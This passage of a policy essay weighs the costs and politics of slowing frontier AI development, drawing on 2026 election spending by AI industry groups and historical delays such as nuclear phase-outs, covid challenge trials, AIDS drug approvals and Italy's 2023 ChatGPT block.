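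Politicians can also mention a cure without opposing AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom a pro-industry group helped elect to Congress in 2026, wanted federal guardrails and said AI "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids".

Levine cites forecasts that AI could raise world GDP by 2% to 10% within a few years. But those forecasts cover everything AI might add, and a rule would remove only part of it. If AI raised GDP by 10% and a rule reduced that gain by one-hundredth, the loss would be 0.1% of GDP.

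Levine also blames regulation for Europe's weakness in technology. Of the world's 50 largest technology companies, 36 are American and 3 are European, and American startups received 165% more venture capital than European ones in 2023. Europe also has many languages, smaller capital markets and national rules that differ from country to country, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from regulation. The comparison is still a persuasive way to show a forgone benefit, because people can see the American companies that Europe lacks.

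The argument that a pause would let China get ahead doesn't depend on an estimate of growth. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," David Sacks said in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. One reply is that few companies propose to pause everything. If American companies were a year ahead, a 90-day wait would use up at most a quarter of their lead, but if they were only three months ahead, the wait could use up all of it. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports to China, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing to report AI incidents.

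Higher prices may bother voters more than lost growth, because they would be paying more rather than missing out. CalChamber has added five AI bills to its annual "Affordability Agenda", arguing that they could stop businesses from using tools that save money. If a rule kept a shop from cutting its costs, customers might pay more. But those bills concern ordinary businesses' use of AI. A rule for a few frontier developers would raise prices much less, unless it delayed cheaper models, and then customers would again be missing out, this time on lower prices, rather than paying more.

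### What the election money bought

Two networks of political groups, both with AI industry money, spent more than $110 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. These figures come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

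| Network | Spending | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

The fight had rich groups on both sides, so it looked more like Wilson's interest-group politics than like Nader against the carmakers. From Olson's account, we might expect the opponents of regulation to spend more, since they seem to have more at stake, but Public First's donors also include people with a large stake in AI.

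Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. The industry did worse in competitive races. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that cryptocurrency and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve called by the morning after the election. Her figures combine two industries, and Republicans were losing for other reasons too.

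The networks spent most heavily against each other in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act as a state legislator, ran in the Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June even though his supporters spent more, so money alone can't explain the result. The attacks may have worked better than the support, or voters may have preferred another candidate regardless.

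Bores's defeat also hurt the industry. Safety advocates mobilized, OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Both networks largely avoided competitive races in the general election. By late October, only 5% of the spending that Sledge analyzed had gone to those races.

There is also no good evidence that the money made the public worry more about delay. Industry spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), but voters who noticed AI didn't necessarily become friendlier to it. By Election Day, two-thirds of them said AI would do society more harm than good. Data centers and hacking incidents were also in the news, so it is impossible to tell what effect the advertising had. The groups could have measured it by showing their ads in randomly chosen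 towns and comparing opinion there with opinion elsewhere.

The industry may not need to change public opinion. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents can block one by persuading 41 senators. Leading the Future's spokesman alluded to this after the election. A senator might respond to a warning about lost investment that voters never hear. But the industry's support doesn't guarantee a politician's loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favor of state AI rules.

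### When the companies ask for limits

Companies usually publicize the cost of a rule that would burden them. When Amodei and Sam Altman call for slower development, investors, politicians and rival companies have to do this instead. Because Amodei and Altman seem to be arguing against their own interests, they may also persuade people who would ignore an activist.

Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of a slowdown, also talks about the benefits it might delay. He opens his November essay with his early career as a biologist looking for better treatments. This habit frustrates thezvi, because Amodei asserts without argument that AI can turn out well.

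Critics attack the companies' credibility by accusing them of regulatory capture. In Wilson's terms, they are saying that an AI rule amounts to client politics, which benefits the leading developers and harms everyone else by weakening competition. Sacks accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" in October 2025. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article sympathetic to Sacks, reports that in August 2026 he compared a proposed testing body to a "DMV for AI" where models would wait in line. Nearly every American driver has waited at the Department of Motor Vehicles, so the comparison makes the cost of delay easy to imagine.

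In September, Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves and said that refusing would show their campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture", The Tribune reported in *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. But a company may have an honest reason to want a law, since its competitors can overtake it if it slows down alone.

The accusation also comes from people who want stronger rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, whose rivals would have to adopt tests it already runs. He doubts that evaluators working inside a company would stay independent, since they might hope to be hired there, and Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Unlike Sacks, who wants the government to leave the companies alone, Karpf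 wants it to enforce rules that the industry hasn't written. Representative Greg Casar goes further and has proposed banning superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Anthropic replies that the laws it supports exempt smaller developers. This is a good answer to the claim that it wants to crush startups, at least for SB 53, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. It is a weaker answer for large rivals, because a company with many safety researchers could meet a demanding standard sooner than one with few, and could keep training while its competitor waited.

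The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's plan could instead put Anthropic at a disadvantage. It would apply first to whichever company had trained a much more capable model, and rivals could use the time to catch up. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race. If Anthropic stayed ahead, it would be the first to have to wait, but if a rival overtook it, the same rule would give it time to recover.

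## Past delays and when the public turned against them

Governments and ethics boards have often done great harm by delaying useful technologies, and the public has mostly put up with the delays. People lost patience when they could name the drug they were waiting for, or when they suddenly feared for their energy supply. The one comparable case for AI is the four weeks in 2023 when Italians couldn't use ChatGPT, but they lost a tool they already had rather than waiting longer for a new one.

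### Nuclear power, vaccine trials and geoengineering

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because of ethical concerns or risks to other people. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger examined three such cases. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) covers nuclear power, and a companion study of the same name covers geoengineering, meaning here the release of particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) covers trials in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease.

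The estimates in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* are very rough, with a factor of ten between the low and high ends.

| Technology | Value forgone | Who held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Voters, governments and regulators |
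| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | Ethics boards |

For the United States, AI Impacts supposes that reactors replace coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. It thinks that with better regulation, nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal:

800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year

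That is about $120 per household. AI Impacts also calculates that the switch would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. That figure is probably too high for recent years, because American coal plants have become much cleaner. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fine particles from these plants killed about 1,600 older Americans in 2020, down from an average of 43,000 a year between 1999 and 2007. If reactors replaced natural gas instead of coal, electricity would cost about the same and the switch would save about 2,000 lives a year.

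American nuclear reactors that companies began building in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those from the 1960s, largely because regulators kept adding safety rules, and companies almost stopped building them. Families could complain about their electricity bills, but they couldn't see how much lower those bills would have been with more reactors.

The estimate for covid vaccines starts from the total cost of the pandemic to the United States, which the Institute for Progress put at $10–22 trillion over 25 months. AI Impacts assumes that challenge trials would have taken two months, compared with four for the ordinary Phase 3 trials. Shortening the pandemic by two months would have saved 2/25 of the total, or $0.8–1.8 trillion, and about 100,000 American lives. A different method gives a much lower estimate of about 20,000 lives saved. About 10,000 fewer Americans a month died in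 the pandemic's second year, when most could get a vaccine, than in its first, so two more months with vaccines would have prevented about twice that many deaths.

Both calculations assume that researchers could have been ready to start by July 2020. Before a challenge trial, researchers have to produce the virus to strict manufacturing standards and work out what dose to give. AI Impacts estimates that this takes at least eight months. By that estimate, researchers who began in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, would have been ready in September and had results in November, the same month Pfizer and Moderna announced their actual results. Challenge trials would therefore have saved time only if researchers had prepared in less than eight months or skipped some of the steps.

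People disagree about how useful the challenge trials would have been. A study described in Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimated that they would have brought vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. But Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* reports that some experts thought challenge trials unnecessary, because so many people were catching covid that ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 participants could get results quickly.

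Some people did object to the delay. An organization called 1DaySooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries who were willing to be infected. But in a Pew Research Center survey in September 2020, when covid was killing hundreds of Americans a day, 78% of Americans were more concerned that vaccine approval would move too fast, and 20% that it would move too slowly. So people may prefer more testing even when they know that a delay could lead to many deaths, including their own.

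Delaying geoengineering is more like slowing AI, because most of the benefits lie in the future. Geoengineering would cost only $1–10 billion a year, but most of the damage it could prevent hasn't happened yet, so people have lost little by waiting. Researchers planned two outdoor experiments after 2010, and neither went ahead. Opponents say nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but the evidence is missing partly because they oppose the experiments that could provide it.

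### Why the delays lasted

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, argues that people blame regulators for approving something harmful, but give them little credit for approving something good and no blame for withholding it. This gives regulators good reason to be cautious, and omission bias among the public would strengthen that incentive.

In the United States, researchers become famous when a medical trial leads to a discovery, but the ethics board that approved the trial may be publicly blamed if it harms someone. The boards don't have to justify their decisions, and researchers can't appeal them. A future AI regulator could face similar incentives if people blamed it for a disaster but not for delaying a cure.

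Blame explains less about nuclear power, because voters sometimes chose to give it up themselves. After the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed its four plants by 1990. A pro-nuclear government elected in 2008 called this a terrible mistake that had cost over €50 billion. AI Impacts converts that to about €1.8 billion a year, which is roughly €70 per household.

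The Italian government planned new reactors, but in 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of voters rejected the plan. The 94% figure exaggerates the opposition, because an Italian referendum of this kind fails if fewer than half of eligible voters turn out, so supporters of the reactors had a reason to stay home. But turnout was about 55%, so roughly half of the electorate voted against nuclear power. These voters had heard the cost in billions of euros and had also just seen television footage of a nuclear plant exploding.

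Korzekwa's main doubt about the three cases is whether anyone in particular gave up very much. The world might gain trillions of dollars a year from geoengineering, but a large country that paid for it would gain only about $10 billion, and other countries would get the rest for free. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone, but the company that runs the reactor can't charge them for it. Korzekwa is also unsure whether Pfizer or Moderna could have profited from an earlier vaccine, although according to the challenge trials study, they could probably have made billions.

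The delays may have lasted because no company or country could have captured most of the value of these technologies, so nobody had much reason to fight them. If so, AI would be harder to delay. Companies can charge for access to their models, and Korzekwa expects them to capture more of AI's value than anyone could with nuclear power or geoengineering, so organized interests would have more to lose from a slowdown.

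The cases also can't show how often restraint succeeds, because AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for technologies that people had held back and left out those that spread despite similar fears. France, for example, responded to the 1973 oil crisis by building reactors without public or parliamentary debate. There were large protests, but France now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

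### AIDS patients and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delayed drugs for decades before patients organized against it. A 1962 law required companies to prove that new drugs worked, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. His work influenced other economists but did not start a mass movement. Someone who died because a company had never developed a drug was unlikely to know that the drug could have existed.

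People with AIDS knew which treatments they were waiting for. On October 11, 1988, about 1,000 people protested at the FDA's offices in Rockville, Maryland. Police arrested 176 of them, and about 550 employees stayed away from work, according to records cited in Grossman's *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution* (2016). Some protesters carried signs written as if by the dead. One sign, in a photograph published with The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, blamed a death on the lack of aerosol pentamidine, a drug that prevents a type of pneumonia common in people with AIDS.

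The advocacy group ACT UP had organized the protest. According to Yandell, in *Picking Up the Pace*, ACT UP wanted the FDA to stop requiring placebo groups in trials of AIDS drugs and to give patients much faster access to promising treatments. A week later, the agency announced that it would speed up approvals.

FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS* lists several changes from those years:

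- From 1987, potential AIDS drugs went to the front of the queue for review, and patients with life-threatening diseases could get some promising drugs before approval.
- From October 1988, the FDA could approve some drugs after mid-sized Phase 2 trials, with little or no Phase 3 testing.
- From December 1992, it could approve a drug based on an indirect measure, such as a blood test, that made a benefit likely. The company had to confirm the benefit later, and the FDA could withdraw the drug if it failed to.

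The protest can't have been the only cause of the October 1988 rules, since an agency can't write such rules in a week. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* reported that they grew out of a request by a deregulation task force under Vice President George Bush, and that some gay activists suspected the White House had timed the announcement to help his presidential campaign. One AIDS doctor said the rules just formalized what the FDA had already done for AZT, the first AIDS drug, which it had approved in 1987 after reviewing it for only three and a half months. But activists had been pressing the agency since before the protest, so they may deserve some of the credit.

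Early access did expand a lot. By July 1988, the FDA had approved only one of four requests to give AIDS patients unapproved drugs under its 1987 rules. Between 1989 and 1991, more than 21,000 people received the unapproved drug ddI, and almost 30,000 received 3TC a few years later. The historical study *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits ACT UP's campaign with speeding up drug approval by two or more years.

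The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found a similar pattern across many diseases. The FDA reviewed a drug faster when the disease it treated got more media coverage, and when the richest organization representing patients with that disease had more money. Which party controlled Congress or the presidency made no clear difference. Carpenter controlled for many clinical factors, but a study like this can't completely rule out other explanations, such as rich patient groups forming around diseases that are easier to treat.

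People with AIDS knew they had the disease, and many knew how little time they had left. They could name the drugs they wanted and the agency delaying access to them. With covid, nobody could have identified which patients an earlier vaccine would have saved, and the 38,000 people who volunteered for challenge trials were mostly campaigning on behalf of strangers.

A slowdown in AI would mostly delay drugs that nobody has discovered yet. Patients can organize for such drugs even though they can't name them. In May 1990, ACT UP protested at the National Institutes of Health to demand more research into AIDS treatments. People with an incurable disease might campaign against an AI slowdown in the same way if they came to believe that AI was their best hope of a cure.

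Some activists later had doubts about the rules for faster approval. The Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members founded, describes the benefit of ddI as modest and notes that the drug occasionally caused fatal inflammation of the pancreas. It thinks a larger trial could have shown in six months, instead of three years, whether the drug worked. In The Nation, Gregg Gonsalves, a veteran of the movement, criticized patient groups that cite ACT UP to argue for further deregulation. If a slowdown in AI led to similar protests, some patients might eventually ask for better testing as well as faster approval.

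### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany shows how people react when an old decision suddenly becomes expensive. After Fukushima, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022. In June 2011, 54% of Germans supported the decision, according to a poll for the broadcaster ARD cited in Lokmat Times' *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase-out* (2023).

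*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated what it cost to shut down more than half of the country's nuclear capacity. The study applied machine learning to hourly power plant data to work out how the electricity system would have run without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The total cost was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or about €75 to €195 per German household, and most of it was the value of lives that air pollution cut short.

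These figures are lower than the total of about $12 billion a year in a working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019). AI Impacts uses a breakdown that fits the older total, with $1.6 billion in extra operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 additional deaths a year. Germany also saved about $0.2 billion a year from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents. The balance could be different for someone who thinks experts greatly underestimate that risk, but Jarvis and colleagues say policymakers would have to overestimate it significantly for the phase-out to look worthwhile.

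None of the 1,100 people who died would have known that the phase-out was the cause. A doctor might have blamed smoking or age, and few Germans understood how harmful local air pollution was, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. The closures also raised electricity prices, but customers couldn't tell by how much. Most electricity producers earned more as a result, so they had little reason to draw attention to the increase.

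German opinion on closing the last nuclear reactors changed quickly in 2022. Köcher (2022), in *Deutschland*, reports polls in which the Allensbach Institute asked Germans whether to keep the reactors running past the end of the year. In February, 35% said yes. Russia then invaded Ukraine, energy prices rose sharply, and Germans began to fear running out of gas. In March, 57% said yes. Even among supporters of the Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, the share rose from 13% to 32%.

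| Date | Pollster | Against the phase-out | For the phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | ARD | | 54% |
| February 2022 | Allensbach | 35% | 42% |
| March 2022 | Allensbach | 57% | 25% |
| July 2022 | Allensbach | 60% | 25% |
| August 2022 | ARD | 82% | 15% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 65% | 26% |
| March 2026 | SINUS-Institut and YouGov | 53% | 40% |

Only the three Allensbach polls used the same question. In August 2022, half of the 82% wanted the reactors to run for just a few more months, according to World Nuclear News' *Wide public support for keeping German reactors online, say polls*. In April 2023, about half of the 65% also wanted a temporary extension, according to Kyllmann's (2023) *Two thirds of Germans against shutting down last nuclear power plants*. Many people wanted to postpone the phase-out until the crisis was over rather than abandon it.

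The polls can't separate the effects of higher prices, fear of shortages and the wish to stop buying Russian gas, though Köcher emphasizes uncertainty about supply. Air pollution almost certainly didn't change people's minds, because it had been killing about as many people every year since the closures began. Germans turned against the phase-out within a month when their heating was threatened, after a decade in which its cost of several billion euros a year had done little to change their views.

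The reactors were also still running, and everyone knew when they would close. Keeping them open would have been much easier than building new ones, and closing them during an energy crisis looked wasteful. The change in opinion still had little effect on policy. The government kept the last three reactors open for an extra three and a half months, then closed them on April 15, 2023.

Support for the phase-out may have recovered since then. In SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026), a survey of 1,944 adults, 40% said closing the reactors had been right. Half of the respondents supported nuclear power as a way to lower electricity costs, but they chose solar, wind and hydropower more often than nuclear for Germany's future power supply. People who turn against an AI slowdown during a crisis might likewise support it again afterward.

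### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train ChatGPT and no way to keep out young children. OpenAI blocked the chatbot in Italy and restored it on April 28, after adding an age check, giving users more information about their data, and letting them object to its use in training.

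The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the block affected programmers. They used hourly data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, on more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italian output with the change elsewhere to rule out causes that affected all of Europe. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians became more interested in tools for getting around the block, such as virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country.

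A fall of 50% is hard to believe. ChatGPT was only four months old, many programmers hadn't started using it, and the rest had worked without it the previous autumn. In a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found more mixed effects. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. The block clearly disrupted some people's work, but the studies don't give a reliable figure for how much output Italy lost.

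Investors may have reacted too. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian companies by how much generative AI could affect their work. During the block, shares in the more exposed companies returned about 9% less than shares in the less exposed ones. That difference seems far too large to result only from losing a chatbot for a month. Investors might have feared that the block would last or that Italy would restrict other AI tools. The more exposed companies may also have had a bad month for other reasons.

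The public reaction was mild compared with the AIDS protests. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the block disproportionate and said nearly all online services raised privacy issues. Some users got around the block, much as American AIDS patients had smuggled in unapproved drugs. No mass movement formed to bring ChatGPT back, but people knew OpenAI was negotiating with the regulator, and the block ended before most of them had much reason to organize.

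Italians lost a tool that some of them used every day, while people across the European Union had to wait that same year for one they had never used. Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, partly because Ireland's data protection regulator had questions about privacy. The wait was twice as long as Italy's block and affected far more people, yet it attracted much less attention, perhaps partly because Europeans could use ChatGPT in the meantime.

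People can object to losing a tool even when the replacement is supposed to be better. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had grown attached to the old model's personality, and they complained so much that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A pause in training would leave existing models in place, and users would only wait longer for the next one, as they did when Anthropic postponed its main training run by at least six weeks.

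### What people would want to be paid to give up AI

More than a billion people now use AI, and many pay nothing for it, so companies' revenue doesn't measure how much users value it. Economists can instead ask people how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a while. Someone who would stop using AI for a month for $100 but not for $90 values a month of AI at between $90 and $100.

In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American users would need $98 on average to give up generative AI for a month. With 82 million users, that comes to about $96 billion a year:

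82 million × $98 × 12 = $96 billion

By early 2026, AI was worth $172 billion a year to its American users, according to Stanford University's AI Index, and the value to the median user had tripled within a year. The total averages nearly $1,300 per American household, although the benefits go only to households that use AI.

These numbers are much higher than the few dollars a month that people in the earlier survey said they would pay for AI agents. The surveys covered different products, and a few very large answers can raise an average far above the median, which may explain part of the gap. But people also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, so the estimates are a good guide to how users would react to losing AI, but a poor one to how they would react to waiting for a better version.

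A slowdown would also affect everyone at once, but the surveys ask people about giving up AI while others keep it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that American college students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 on average for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Some of AI's value may work the same way, since a student who gives up AI might fall behind classmates who still use it, but not if the whole class lost it.

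Even with these doubts, we can roughly compare losing today's AI with waiting for future AI. At $172 billion a year, losing access for 90 days would cost American users about $42 billion, or $320 per household. In the earlier 1-point example, delaying future AI by 90 days costs $2.5 trillion in today's money, about 60 times as much. Users would probably still complain far more about losing access, because they would notice it the next time they opened the app.

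### New technologies and entrenched ones

Some people argue that governments can restrain a new technology much more easily than one the economy already depends on. Many people worry about climate change, but the world keeps burning fossil fuels because replacing them is slow and expensive. Genetically modified crops faced weaker opposition, yet many countries restricted them, because farmers could keep growing their existing crops. Nuclear power was somewhere in between, as the United States kept most of its existing reactors running but built hardly any new ones.

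The crops also offered a benefit whose loss few people in rich countries noticed. Scientists developed Golden Rice to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which can blind or kill children. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that delays in approving it had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India over the previous decade. The children who might have benefited were mostly poor, and their parents had probably never heard of the rice.

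Entrenchment is only part of the explanation. Nuclear arsenals grew for decades despite public opposition because the United States and the Soviet Union each feared falling behind, though the arsenals eventually shrank. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, even though refrigerators and spray cans around the world relied on them. Manufacturers had found substitutes, so people could still refrigerate their food. Germany gave up reactors that had supplied about a fifth of its electricity, but the process took 12 years, and the country had coal plants and imports to fall back on.

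Today's AI models are becoming entrenched, and a ban would take away something people use for work, school and companionship. Users don't depend on the models that a slowdown would delay, because those models are still new or don't exist yet. If this argument is right, voters should tolerate a pause in training much more easily than a ban on ChatGPT. The mild reaction to Bard's late arrival in Europe is consistent with this.

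But frontier AI is harder to restrain than a new crop because the industry that builds it is already entrenched. Investors have paid for future models in advance, and construction workers and pension funds depend on companies continuing to build. Competition with China also makes AI more like nuclear weapons than rice. If a government delayed the next model, voters might not miss it, but they could object if their shares lost value or if they feared another country would build it first.

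People also get used to a new model quickly. When Italy blocked ChatGPT four months after its release, some Italians looked for ways around the block. The wait of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan would take little from the public, because it would restrict how a company used a new model in its own research. If a regulator instead withdrew a model after hospitals had begun to rely on it, doctors and patients would notice within hours.

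Korzekwa points out that restrictions on nuclear plants also slowed the technology. Companies built fewer reactors, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and nuclear power remained too expensive to spread. An AI pause that left existing models running would do less to stop AI from spreading. Businesses would keep finding new uses for the models they had, and more people might be impatient for a new model by the time the pause ended.
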